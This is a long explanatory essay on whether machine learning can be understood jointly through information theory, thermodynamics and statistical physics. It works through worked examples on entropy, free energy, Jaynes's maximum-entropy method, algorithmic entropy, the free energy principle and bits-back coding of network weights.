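# Whether machine learning can be understood jointly through computer science, information theory, thermodynamics and physics

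## The question and the quantities it turns on

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The program is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the formula fits the examples. Researchers describe this process with terms from four older fields. They took program length and the number of steps a program takes from computer science, and entropy and code length from information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. They took free energy and dissipation from thermodynamics, the study of heat and work, and phases and thermal noise from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of heat from that of very many particles.

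Several authors hold that these vocabularies belong to a single account of learning. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher who trained as a physicist, argues this most directly. His lecture slides, *Free Energy is All You Need*, derive the physicist's free energy and the statistician's side by side and conclude that free energy is "the bridge" between AI and the natural sciences. His book *Generative AI and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2026) extends the claim to most methods of generating images and molecules and closes with a chapter on unification. Shimazaki's *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I* (2019) uses much the same concepts to offer a "unified view" of how organisms adapt. *Thermodynamic learning* (2026) takes the idea most literally and asks whether a physical system governed only by textbook statistical mechanics can itself learn from labelled examples.

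Adriaans, in *The philosophy of learning*, brings in computer science as well. On this view learning is the compression of data by a program. The data from which anyone can learn are those that a program can compress without too much effort, and such data come from systems with low thermodynamic entropy, living things among them. The last step looks doubtful. A machine that runs far from equilibrium can print random digits all day, and nobody can compress those. The argument needs "entropy" to mean the same thing for the machine and for its output, which is exactly what a sceptic would question. (Adriaans, for what it's worth, also expects that no general theory will ever explain what learning exactly is.)

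Other researchers use the same formulas but claim much less for them. *TherML* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) builds a thermodynamics of machine learning, including a first law, and describes it as a formal analogy "without any physical content". *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) concludes that the free energies in models of intelligent behaviour share a name with the physical one mainly because the formulas look alike. The disagreement matters in practice. An engineer can learn something about a network from a theorem about gases if one account covers both, but if the two only resemble each other, the theorem is at best a source of ideas.

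### A biased coin as a message

A coin that lands heads three times in four is enough to introduce most of the quantities. Suppose someone watches the tosses and reports them to a friend in zeros and ones. The best code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome of probability p, so heads costs 0.415 bits and tails costs 2. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender can code many tosses together.) The average cost per toss is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.811 bits. This average is the Shannon entropy of the coin:

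H(p) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

Now let the sender believe, wrongly, that the coin is fair. The code then spends 1 bit on every toss where 0.811 would do. The waste, 0.189 bits, is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the true distribution p and the distribution q for which the sender built the code:

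D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order in which they are compared. Reporting a fair coin with the code for the biased one wastes 0.208 bits, compared with 0.189 bits for the reverse.

Entropy is a property of the coin, not of any particular run of tosses. For a single string, computer scientists use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string on some fixed general-purpose computer. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) draws the same contrast between entropy, which is an average over a distribution, and Kolmogorov complexity, which measures one object. A very short program can print a million tosses that alternate perfectly, but a typical million tosses of the biased coin need a program of about 811,000 bits. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov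 complexity in general, and even when a short description exists, it can be hard to find in practice. Adriaans gives the examples of the digits of π and a well-encrypted file, which both have short descriptions but look like noise. Information theory by itself deals only with how short a description is, not with how hard it is to find.

### The same coin as a physical system

Let heads and tails now be the two states of a very small object, a magnetic particle say, in surroundings at a fixed temperature T. Tails has more energy than heads by an amount ε, and thermal jostling keeps flipping the object from one state to the other. In the long run the share of time it spends in each state follows the Boltzmann distribution:

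p(s) = e^(−E(s)/kT) / Z

Here E(s) is the energy of the state, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The object reproduces the biased coin when ε = kT ln 3, about 4.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. With ε fixed at this value, the object is nearly always heads when the surroundings are very cold, and heads and tails become almost equally likely when they are very hot.

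Thermodynamic free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the average energy and S the thermodynamic entropy. It limits how much work a system can do at a fixed temperature. Gottwald and Braun give the example of a box of molecules. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if they move randomly, the same energy cannot all become work. In statistical physics, S equals k times the Shannon entropy in nats. This formula led the physicist Edwin Jaynes to treat physical entropy as a case of informational entropy.

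The object need not be in its Boltzmann distribution p. Someone may have just prepared it in some other distribution q, and that has a free energy too. Three lines give its size:

F(q) = Σ q(s) E(s) + kT Σ q(s) ln q(s)

F(q) = −kT ln Z + kT Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/p(s)], because E(s) = −kT ln p(s) − kT ln Z

F(q) = F_min + kT D(q‖p)

Since relative entropy is never negative, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy. Any other distribution's free energy is higher by kT times its relative entropy from Boltzmann. If the particle is equally likely to be in either of its two states, the excess is 0.144 kT, or about 6 × 10⁻²² joules. This is the most work anyone could get by letting the particle relax to the Boltzmann distribution, so relative entropy measures available work, in units of kT, as well as wasted code length.

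### The coin as something to learn

A learner starts without knowing the coin's bias. Suppose the model has a single weight w, its probability for heads, and the training data are eight tosses, seven of them heads. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the average code length the model gives to the data. Networks that label images or predict the next word of a text mostly use this loss. Training moves w to 7/8, where the loss is 0.544 bits per toss. On new tosses of the same coin, the model's average code length is 0.894 bits. The difference of 0.351 bits is the generalisation gap. No model can average below 0.811 bits on new tosses of this coin, so the training loss of 0.544 must partly reflect a chance excess of heads in the training data.

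Shimazaki defines learning as adjusting a model's parameters to bring its distribution as close as possible to the true one, measured by relative entropy. By that measure, the trained model's distribution is still 0.083 bits from the coin's.

A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over weights instead of one value. The prior is the distribution before the data, and the posterior is the distribution after the data. The posterior equals the prior times the probability that each weight gives to the data, divided by a constant that makes the result add up to one. With a prior that treats all values of w alike, seven heads and one tail produce a posterior that peaks at 7/8 and has a mean of 0.8. The constant is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which is 1/72 for the exact sequence observed. Minus its logarithm, 4.28 nats or 6.17 bits, is the Bayesian free energy.

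For a network with billions of weights nobody can compute that average. The usual way round is to pick a manageable distribution q over the weights and adjust it to minimise the variational free energy:

F(q) = (average of −ln p(data | w) under q) + D(q‖prior)

The first term measures how poorly the model fits the data, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp reached this expression in 1993 by counting the bits in a message. If we replace the energy of the magnetic particle with minus the log of the prior times the likelihood, and set kT = 1, the same steps give F(q) = −ln p(data) + D(q‖posterior). The two cases correspond as follows.

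| | Magnetic particle | Weights of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the state s | the weight w |
| Energy | E(s), a property of the material | −ln (prior × probability of the data) |
| Distribution with the lowest free energy | Boltzmann | posterior |
| Lowest free energy | −kT ln Z | −ln (average probability of the data) |
| Excess of any other distribution | kT × relative entropy | relative entropy |
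| Unit | joules | nats |

Researchers disagree about the last row. Multiplying 4.28 nats by kT at room temperature gives 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but the matching algebra does not settle whether that figure corresponds to any heat or work. Gottwald and Braun also point to a difference of purpose. The variational free energy is an error measure, useful because a learner can evaluate it without knowing the exact posterior, and other error measures with the same minimum would also work. It did not arise from weighing energy against disorder. However, brains are thermodynamic systems, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that some neuroscientists explore a physical interpretation.

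The temperature of a learning system can be defined in more than one way. The table sets kT to 1. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, instead treat the number of samples as inverse temperature. With few samples, many weights remain plausible, much as a hot body moves among many states. They acknowledge at least one rival proposal. In physics, temperature is measured with a thermometer and can't be chosen this way, so it seems fair to ask anyone who speaks of a learning system's temperature which quantity they mean and why.

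### Four grades of link, and a test

"Free energy" can thus link two sciences in quite different ways, so it helps to grade the links. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2024), in *Free energy*, did something similar for the free energy principle, the proposal that brains and organisms minimise variational free energy. They sorted the claims in the debate over it into three kinds, separating mathematical claims from empirical ones. For learning systems, four grades are more convenient.

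Two quantities have the *same equation* when their formulas agree term by term, without any assumption about the world. One example is the relative-entropy form of free energy. Another is description length, the length of a message that sends a model and then the data encoded using that model. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) writes this length as −log p(model) − log p(data | model), so the most probable model given the data also has the shortest description.

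A *theorem under assumptions* carries over if certain conditions hold, but those conditions may be false. Alemi and Fischer give an example. In a Markov process, where the next state depends only on the present one, the relative entropy to the stationary distribution never increases. If training is a Markov process with fixed transition probabilities, and its stationary distribution has the Boltzmann form, then the training objective cannot rise from one step to the next. This result closely resembles the second law of thermodynamics, but both conditions must be checked for the actual training algorithm.

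In a physical account of learning, the learner is a device, and the question is how many joules of energy it must dissipate. Wolpert's *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation* splits the entropy that flows out of any physical computer into three parts. The Landauer cost is the drop in the Shannon entropy of the computer's states. The mismatch cost is the drop in relative entropy between the actual distribution of inputs and a reference distribution that depends on the device. The remainder depends on the details of the hardware. This connects relative entropy to energy, but the distributions are over the machine's states, not beliefs about weights. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) applies this style of reasoning to estimate a lower bound on the energy needed to fit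 a straight line.

In an *analogy*, quantities in one science play roles like those in another, but they need not behave alike beyond the features that someone built in. The first law of learning in *TherML* is an example. It relates small changes in four measures of information as the ordinary first law relates heat, work and energy. Alemi and Fischer themselves call its content "fairly vacuous", since it amounts to the existence of a smooth function and its derivatives.

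Two sciences reinforce each other when a result in one yields a prediction in the other that could have failed. This test, rather than a link's grade, determines whether the link is useful. A shared equation does not pass by itself, because an identity cannot fail, but it may help turn a result in one science into a testable prediction in the other. An analogy can pass if it leads someone to measure something and the measurement agrees with it.

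LaMont and Wiggins observe that in well-behaved models with plenty of data, each parameter adds 1/(2N) nats to the expected loss on a new observation, where N is the number of samples. This parallels the equipartition theorem, by which each degree of freedom of a body at temperature T has ½kT of energy, and the match is exact to leading order. For one parameter and eight tosses, the rule gives 0.0625 nats. The coin model above was off by 0.058, though with so few tosses the closeness is partly luck. As LaMont and Wiggins say, statisticians already knew the rule, so the physics analogy is a new explanation of it but made no new prediction that could have failed.

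*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) develops an admitted analogy into a hypothesis about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. SGD takes repeated small steps that lower the loss as estimated on random batches of data. The hypothesis is that SGD with a fixed learning rate, or step size, minimises a free energy U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the spread of the weights, measured as an entropy, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. The hypothesis would be false if one learning rate left the weights in a distribution with a higher U − TS than some other available distribution, at every temperature the hypothesis allows.

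Experimenters are well placed to look for such failures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that should make quantitative predictions which simple, repeatable experiments can check. It points out that researchers can measure every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, whereas the founders of statistical mechanics could not measure a gas in such detail.

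## Whether entropy is one quantity in physics, statistics and computation

If thermodynamic entropy is k times a Shannon entropy, heat absorbed at a known temperature corresponds to a code length. Melting a gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes 334 joules, which raises its entropy by 1.22 joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the increase is about 1.3 × 10²³ bits, or 3.8 bits per molecule. On the informational reading, this is the extra length of a message reporting the exact arrangement of the molecules. But nobody sends such a message, and someone who knew nothing about molecules would measure the same 334 joules. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether joules per kelvin and bits measure the same quantity.

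### Jaynes's derivation

Physicists usually derive probabilities from the mechanics of molecules and added assumptions about how they move. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, instead asked what probabilities a person should assign when they know only a few measured averages. His answer was the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy among all those that agree with the measurements, because any other would assume information the person doesn't have.

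Suppose the person knows the energy Eᵢ of each state of a system and its average energy U. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ while keeping Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢEᵢ = U. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and looks for the point where small changes in the probabilities no longer change

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − U)

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0, and therefore

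pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution, with β where physicists write 1/kT. The multiplier β is also the rate at which the maximum entropy grows with U. In thermodynamics, entropy S grows with energy at the rate 1/T, so if S is k times the Shannon entropy, β must equal 1/kT.

Suppose a particle has three states, at energies 0, ε and 2ε, and an average energy of 4ε/7. In a Boltzmann distribution, each state is less likely than the one below it by a constant factor, and a factor of ½ gives this average. The probabilities are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the entropy is 0.956 nats. Other distributions with the same average energy have less entropy. For example, probabilities of 3/7, 4/7 and 0 give 0.683 nats, and 5/7, 0 and 2/7 give 0.598 nats. The factor ½ also determines the temperature, since it equals e^(−ε/kT), which makes kT equal to 1.44ε.

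Jaynes concluded that statistical mechanics is a form of statistical inference. He argued that its rules hold "independently of experimental verification", because its predictions are the best estimates the available information allows, even if they turn out to be wrong. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* uses physics only to enumerate the states and their properties correctly. It does not assume ergodicity, which means that a system left to itself eventually explores all the states its energy allows.

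An older explanation of why the method works goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the particles. Suppose 700 of these particles share a total energy of 400ε. The number of ways to put 400 of them in the lowest state, 200 in the middle one and 100 in the top one is more than 10⁸¹ times the number of ways to put 300 in the lowest and 400 in the middle. If all arrangements are equally likely, the particles will almost always be close to the maximum-entropy distribution. The notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* points out that for very large systems the two calculations agree on the entropy per particle. So the success of Jaynes's method with gases and crystals doesn't show that the inferential reading is right. But Boltzmann's count has to assume that arrangements in the world are equally likely, which is the kind of premise Jaynes wanted to avoid.

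He avoided less of it than he hoped. Suppose a spectroscopist finds that the middle energy belongs to two distinct states. Maximising entropy over four states with the same average energy gives the three energies probabilities of 0.510, 0.408 and 0.082. The middle energy's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.41, and kT falls to 1.09ε. The person could not have learned of the second state from information about averages.

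For continuous quantities, the same problem becomes the choice of a reference measure, which sets how much weight each region of possibilities gets before any data arrive. A distribution that is uniform in speed is not uniform in kinetic energy, so "maximally uncertain" has no meaning until someone chooses the measure. Physicists use volume in phase space, the space of all positions and momenta, because the equations of motion preserve that volume.

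The constraints raise a similar difficulty. Fixing the average of the squared energy would work equally well mathematically, but would give the wrong distribution for a body in a heat bath. In *Degeneration and Entropy*, Chua observes that before Jaynes the physical set-up determined the distribution: Boltzmann's for a body in contact with a large heat bath, and equal probabilities at a single energy for an isolated body. He asks why anyone should want to keep physical hypotheses out of physics. He also argues that Shannon's formula is compatible with both views of probability, since it measures how flat a distribution is, whether its numbers are frequencies or degrees of belief. That seems right, since a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads has an entropy of 0.811 bits on either view, and every step of Jaynes's derivation still holds if probabilities are frequencies.

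### What a calorimeter measures

A harder objection is that thermodynamic entropy is defined by heat and temperature, which do not depend on anyone's knowledge. *Entropy and knowledge* adds that thermodynamics does not need ensembles, the imaginary collections of systems over which statistical physicists average.

In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) took the entropy measured by calorimetry as the standard that a statistical definition must match. He proved that when a fluid passes slowly through a series of equilibrium states, k times the Shannon entropy of its Boltzmann distribution changes by exactly the heat added divided by the temperature, even when its particles exert forces on each other. For any other distribution with the same average energy, the Shannon entropy is lower than the measured entropy. For example, a large collection of three-state particles prepared with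 probabilities 3/7, 4/7 and 0 has a Shannon entropy of 0.683 nats per particle, but the equilibrium entropy at that energy is 0.956k per particle.

Jaynes used the difference between Shannon entropy and measured entropy to prove the second law in a few lines. The two are equal for a gas in equilibrium. If a piston is then pushed without letting heat in or out, the equations of motion keep the Shannon entropy exactly constant. Once the gas has settled, its measured entropy is the largest Shannon entropy compatible with its new energy, so it cannot be smaller than it was at the start. The proof works only if the gas starts in equilibrium. Jaynes shows why with Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment, in which a sample with no visible magnetisation later develops a large one by itself because of what the experimenter did to it beforehand.

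As for knowledge, Jaynes replied that a physical object has no single entropy. An experimenter who controls the temperature and pressure of a crystal of Rochelle salt measures one entropy function, and another who controls its temperature, strain and electric polarisation measures a different one. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, supposes that argon comes in two kinds that differ only in whether they dissolve in "whifnium", an element nobody has yet discovered. Today's chemists are correct to say that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged. Once chemists discover whifnium, mixing half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin increases the entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin, though every atom may follow the same path as before. A whifnium piston that lets only one kind of argon through can extract 864 joules of work from the mixing. Adding a second piston that lets only the other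 kind through brings the total to 1,729 joules, which equals the temperature times the entropy of mixing.

Jaynes answered the charge that this makes entropy subjective by noting that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, yet it depends on what you know about fish. It also depends on your equipment, and a chemist who knew about the two argons but had no piston would get no work out of them. Jaynes himself says the extra knowledge counts because it comes with extra control. His examples therefore make entropy relative to the variables an experimenter can manipulate, and once those are settled, anyone with a calorimeter will find the same value. Grad (1961), in *The Many Faces of Entropy*, reached much the same position without mentioning knowledge, holding that an entropy value belongs to a chosen mathematical description of a system. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another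 resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, agree that there are many entropies.

Because entropy is relative to the variables one knows about, the second law can appear to fail. Someone with hidden pistons can turn heat entirely into work in front of a chemist who knows of only one kind of argon, and to the chemist this will look like a violation. Jaynes advises looking for the missing variable. This makes the law very hard to refute, although the search could at least find nothing.

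The strongest identification, that thermodynamic entropy is an observer's uncertainty, faces a more serious problem. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, Shalizi considers an observer who follows a system and updates by Bayes's rule. The equations of motion leave the observer's uncertainty unchanged between observations, and each observation lowers it on average. The observer's entropy therefore falls with time, contrary to the second law. Resetting to maximum entropy after each measurement would avoid this, but Shalizi considers that inconsistent inference. In response, *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2015) tracks the cross entropy instead, which is the average code length when the updated distribution describes the system but the code was designed for the distribution from before the observation. This quantity stays constant in a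 closed system and increases in an open one. A simpler response is to identify entropy with uncertainty only at equilibrium, since Jaynes's 1965 proof doesn't need the two to be identical away from it.

### The entropy of a single state

Jaynes thought it a mistake to look for an entropy that belongs to a microstate, the exact position and velocity of every particle. Such attempts, he wrote, "have never succeeded and never ceased". Algorithmic entropy is the best recent attempt. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, trace it to Charles Bennett, who took the entropy of a state x to be its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. Wojciech Zurek proved that the average of K over a distribution equals the Shannon entropy up to a constant, provided the programs may consult the distribution for free. Péter Gács added a term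 for size:

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

Here x is a cell, a region of phase space whose points share the same description, and π(x) is its volume. If each cell is a macrostate, such as a litre of argon at a given temperature, K(x) is a few thousand bits and nearly all the entropy comes from log π(x), which is Boltzmann's entropy. If the cells are tiny and equal in volume, their entropies differ only through K(x). A gas with all its particles in one spot then has low entropy because a short program can print the repeated coordinates.

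Ebtekar and Hutter prove a second law for this quantity. Up to a constant, the chance that the entropy drops by more than b bits is below 2⁻ᵇ. Even a drop of 1,000 bits, which is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin, is therefore extremely unlikely. The same approach yields a version of Landauer's principle, which concerns the heat released when information is erased. The theorem needs neither equilibrium nor a probability distribution over starting states, but it does assume that the cells form a Markov process. Which physical systems have such cells, even approximately, is an open problem. Jaynes had dismissed proofs that divide phase space into cells, arguing that the division is artificial. The Markov condition partly answers him, because the system's dynamics determine whether a division satisfies it.

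The two entropies come apart for a computer memory that holds the first million binary digits of π. Someone who takes the digits for coin tosses will assign the memory a million bits of entropy. Its algorithmic entropy is tiny by comparison, since a short program prints the digits, and the difference has a value in joules. With K in bits, the algorithmic free energy of a state is

F(x) = E(x) − K(x) kT ln 2

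At 300 kelvin, a memory holding a million bits of π has nearly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules more free energy than one holding a million random bits. This is because a machine with a program that computes π can reversibly reset the digits to zeros, and a blank memory can be used to turn heat into work.

Ebtekar and Hutter also imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The charge calculated from Shannon entropy is half of a full charge. This is the correct average over many such robots, but each robot has either a full charge or none.

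The two entropies agree when the distribution has a short description, most of its samples have about the same code length, and the actual state is one of those typical samples. A gas in equilibrium easily meets these conditions. Ebtekar and Hutter warn that states produced by an intricate computation may not, because no suitable distribution may exist for them. The stored weights of a trained network may be such a state, since they are one particular string that a long program produced from a large body of data.

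The algorithmic view also corrects a popular extension of Jaynes by counting the entropy of the observer's record. *Entropy and Temperature*, a forum essay, argues that entropy and temperature are "in the mind", so a glass of hot water is cold to anyone who knows the state of every molecule. But that knowledge has to be stored somewhere. The water and an exact record of it have a joint algorithmic entropy of about K(x), since one program can print both. The record's owner can use it to reduce the water's entropy to almost nothing, but the record still has an entropy of K(x) afterwards, so the total hasn't changed.

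Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is not computable. A program that prints x shows that K(x) is no larger than the program's length, but no algorithm can certify that a given string's K is large. If one could, a short program could search for the first string certified to have high complexity and print it, giving that string a short description and contradicting the certificate. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that any entropy that obeys the second law must share this limitation. If an algorithm could certify large values of some other entropy, a short program could find a state x with high entropy. A computer that already held x could use that program to make a second copy, use the copy to erase the original reversibly, and then run the program backwards to remove the copy. The entropy would fall from a large value to almost zero, which violates the second law. In practice, researchers use probability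 distributions to get lower bounds that hold for most samples but are not guaranteed for any particular one.

K also depends on the choice of computer. The effect is small for macroscopic bodies. Even if translating between two computers took a program of 12 gibibytes, the entropies calculated with them would differ by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. For a small memory, however, that program could be longer than the stored data.

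Thermodynamics can also serve as a model for computer science. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats programs as the states of a physical system and defines algorithmic versions of pressure, heat and work. It argues that algorithmic entropy is a special case of the entropy of statistical mechanics. This is mathematically correct, but the "heat" in the theory is not physical heat.

### The free energy principle

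The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the broadest claim of unity, and develops it at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, summarise the principle as the claim that any self-organising system with a suitable statistical boundary behaves as if it were performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings. In machine learning an engineer chooses to minimise variational free energy, but Friston claims that cells and brains minimise it anyway, because persisting as a distinct thing requires it.

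The argument sorts variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones. For a cell, the membrane stands between the chemistry inside and the world outside. It then assumes a Markov blanket, which means that for anyone who knows the sensory and active states, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. It also assumes that no solenoidal flows, the circulating currents that keep a system out of equilibrium, couple the inside to the outside. Given all this, the average motion of the system points down the slope of

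F = −ln p(b) + D(q‖p(external states | b))

where b is the state of the blanket and q is the distribution over external states that the internal state encodes. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on −ln p(b), the surprise of the blanket state. A last step links each most likely internal state to a most likely external one, so that the inside appears to track the outside.

This F is variational free energy, with states of the environment taking the place of a learner's weights. It is measured in nats, not joules, and can move in the opposite direction to the organism's thermodynamic free energy. A growing seedling stores energy that a fire could later release, so its thermodynamic free energy rises, while on Friston's account it keeps its variational free energy low. Early versions of the principle blurred the distinction between the two by starting from a premise that sounds thermodynamic,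 that an organism needs to stay in a low-entropy configuration against forces pushing it towards equilibrium.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the derivation on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, linear equations with random noise and weak coupling, for which they could calculate exact answers. These systems had both a Markov blanket and the required absence of solenoidal coupling only within a very narrow range of parameters. That range requires a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. A boundary can fail to be a blanket when the systems on either side have memory. Suppose two people in separate rooms communicate only through a noticeboard that shows the latest message. Because both remember earlier messages, what one is thinking still gives information about what the other is thinking, even to someone who has read the board.

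They also found a gap in the last step, which uses the average motion of all systems with a given blanket state to infer how one system's average state will change. These differ even in linear systems, because the average motion ignores the system's history. They compare this to evolution, where a population may maximise fitness on average, but one can predict little from that about what a particular animal will do next.

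Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in his work on Bayesian networks, as a feature of models that modellers can use to identify which variables to ignore when predicting another. Friston treats the blanket as a real boundary between an organism and the world, which the success of the mathematics does not justify.

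In reply to Aguilera and colleagues, Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that their derivations are largely correct and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of distributions over states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* develops a related connection, in which active inference, the theory of perception and action built on the principle, is the mathematical dual of maximising entropy over paths under constraints, for systems in noisy motion. If so, the path version descends from Jaynes's method and is open to the questions his critics asked after 1957 about which constraints to impose and what about the world justifies them.

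According to the same work, Friston responds to the complaint that the principle is unfalsifiable by saying that it is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability is not a clear goal for it. Active inference can be wrong, however, and researchers have begun to test it against rival theories of the brain. Because no experiment could count against the principle itself, any evidence that physics has added to our understanding of learning would have to come from such tests.

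## Sending a network as a message, where code length equals free energy

The variational free energy of a network's weights is also the length of a message, and this interpretation needs no assumptions about organisms or heat. Suppose two people have the same 50,000 photographs, but only one of them knows what each photograph shows and wants to tell the other. The sender could list the labels. If the labels depend on the pictures in some regular way, the sender may need fewer bits to send the weights of a trained network and corrections for its mistakes. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp used this problem to decide how complicated a network should be, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They followed Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, by which the best network is the one whose weights and corrections take the fewest bits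 in total.

### What precision costs

A message of this kind is a two-part code, and its length is

L(w) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, w)

The first part describes the weights w, and the second is the training loss added up over all the examples. For the eight coin tosses with seven heads, a weight of 7/8 makes the second part 4.35 bits long. If the two people agreed on four possible weights (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), naming one of them takes 2 bits, for a total of 6.35 bits. If they agreed on sixteen, naming one takes 4 bits and the total is 8.35 bits, which is more than the 8 bits it takes to list the tosses directly.

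The weights of a network can have any value, so the sender has to round them. Suppose the sender and receiver both expect weights to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). A weight of 0.8 then takes 5.1 bits to send to the nearest 0.1 and 8.4 bits to the nearest 0.01. Each further decimal place adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per weight. Coarser rounding saves these bits but makes the predictions worse, so the corrections get longer.

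If the sender rounds all weights to the same precision and uses normal distributions to code the weights and the errors, the total code length is, up to constants, the sum of the squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Engineers already trained networks to minimise this sum, a method called weight decay. Hinton and van Camp took its success as support for the coding view, but they thought the code wasteful because it gives a weight that hardly affects the output as many decimal places as one that affects it strongly.

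### Getting the random bits back

Their remedy was bits-back coding, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990. Suppose a code has two codewords for the same message, one of 3 bits and one of 5, and the receiver also wants some other file. The sender can use bits of that file to choose between the codewords at random, taking the short one four times in five. The average codeword is then 3.4 bits long, but the receiver recovers an average of 0.72 bits of the other file from the choice of codeword. The net length is 2.68 bits, less than that of the shorter codeword.

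Frey and Hinton turned this into a working algorithm in *Efficient stochastic source coding*. Choosing codewords from the Boltzmann distribution, with each codeword's length as its energy, minimizes the net code length. This net length is the average codeword length minus the entropy of the choice, which is the free energy U − TS with T set to one.

For a network, the sender trains a distribution q over the weights instead of a single set of weights. Let p be the prior both people agreed on, and let t be a very fine rounding step. The exchange goes as follows.

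1. The sender draws weights w from q, and this uses up −log₂ [t q(w)] bits of the other file.
2. The sender transmits w with a code built for the prior, at a cost of −log₂ [t p(w)] bits.
3. The sender transmits the labels with the help of w, at a cost of −log₂ p(labels | inputs, w) bits.
4. The receiver, who now has the labels as well as the inputs, repeats the training, arrives at the same q, and works out which bits of the other file led to the choice of w.

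Subtracting the bits that the receiver gets back in the last step leaves

log₂ [q(w)/p(w)] − log₂ p(labels | inputs, w)

The rounding step t has cancelled. Averaged over q, the first term is the relative entropy of q from the prior and the second is the expected misfit, so the net length of the message is the variational free energy. The receiver must be able to repeat the training exactly, and the code length does not count the computing time.

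Take a single weight with prior N(0, 1) and, after training, a distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. With a rounding step of 0.001, sending the weight costs 11.76 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.69, so the net cost is 3.07 bits. The formula for the relative entropy between two normal distributions gives the same figure directly:

ln(1/0.1) + (0.1² + 0.8² − 1)/2 = 2.13 nats = 3.07 bits

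If this weight must be ten times more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its net code length rises by 3.3 bits to 6.4 bits. If the data provide no information about the weight, q stays equal to the prior and the net code length is zero, however many digits the sender transmits.

### What the identity fixes and what it leaves open

Code length and variational free energy are given by the same equation, with kT equal to 1 because misfit and relative entropy are both message lengths and count equally. Multiplying the relative entropy by a factor λ amounts to choosing a different temperature. The best q is then proportional to the prior times likelihood^(1/λ), and the total is no longer the length of any message.

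Hinton and van Camp had to phase in the code length of the weights to get their method to work. They trained a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 examples. When they counted the full code length of the weights from the start, training quickly settled on a network that ignored its inputs and always gave the average answer. So they multiplied that length by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in stages. A factor of 0.05 treats every example as if it had occurred twenty times. In physical terms, they started with a cold system and warmed it up, whereas metallurgists anneal a metal by cooling it slowly.

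The best of five runs, tested on 420 other molecules, had 0.286 times the squared error of always guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network with no penalty on its weights, and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay. But the network that ignored its inputs still gave the shortest message. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing the weights.

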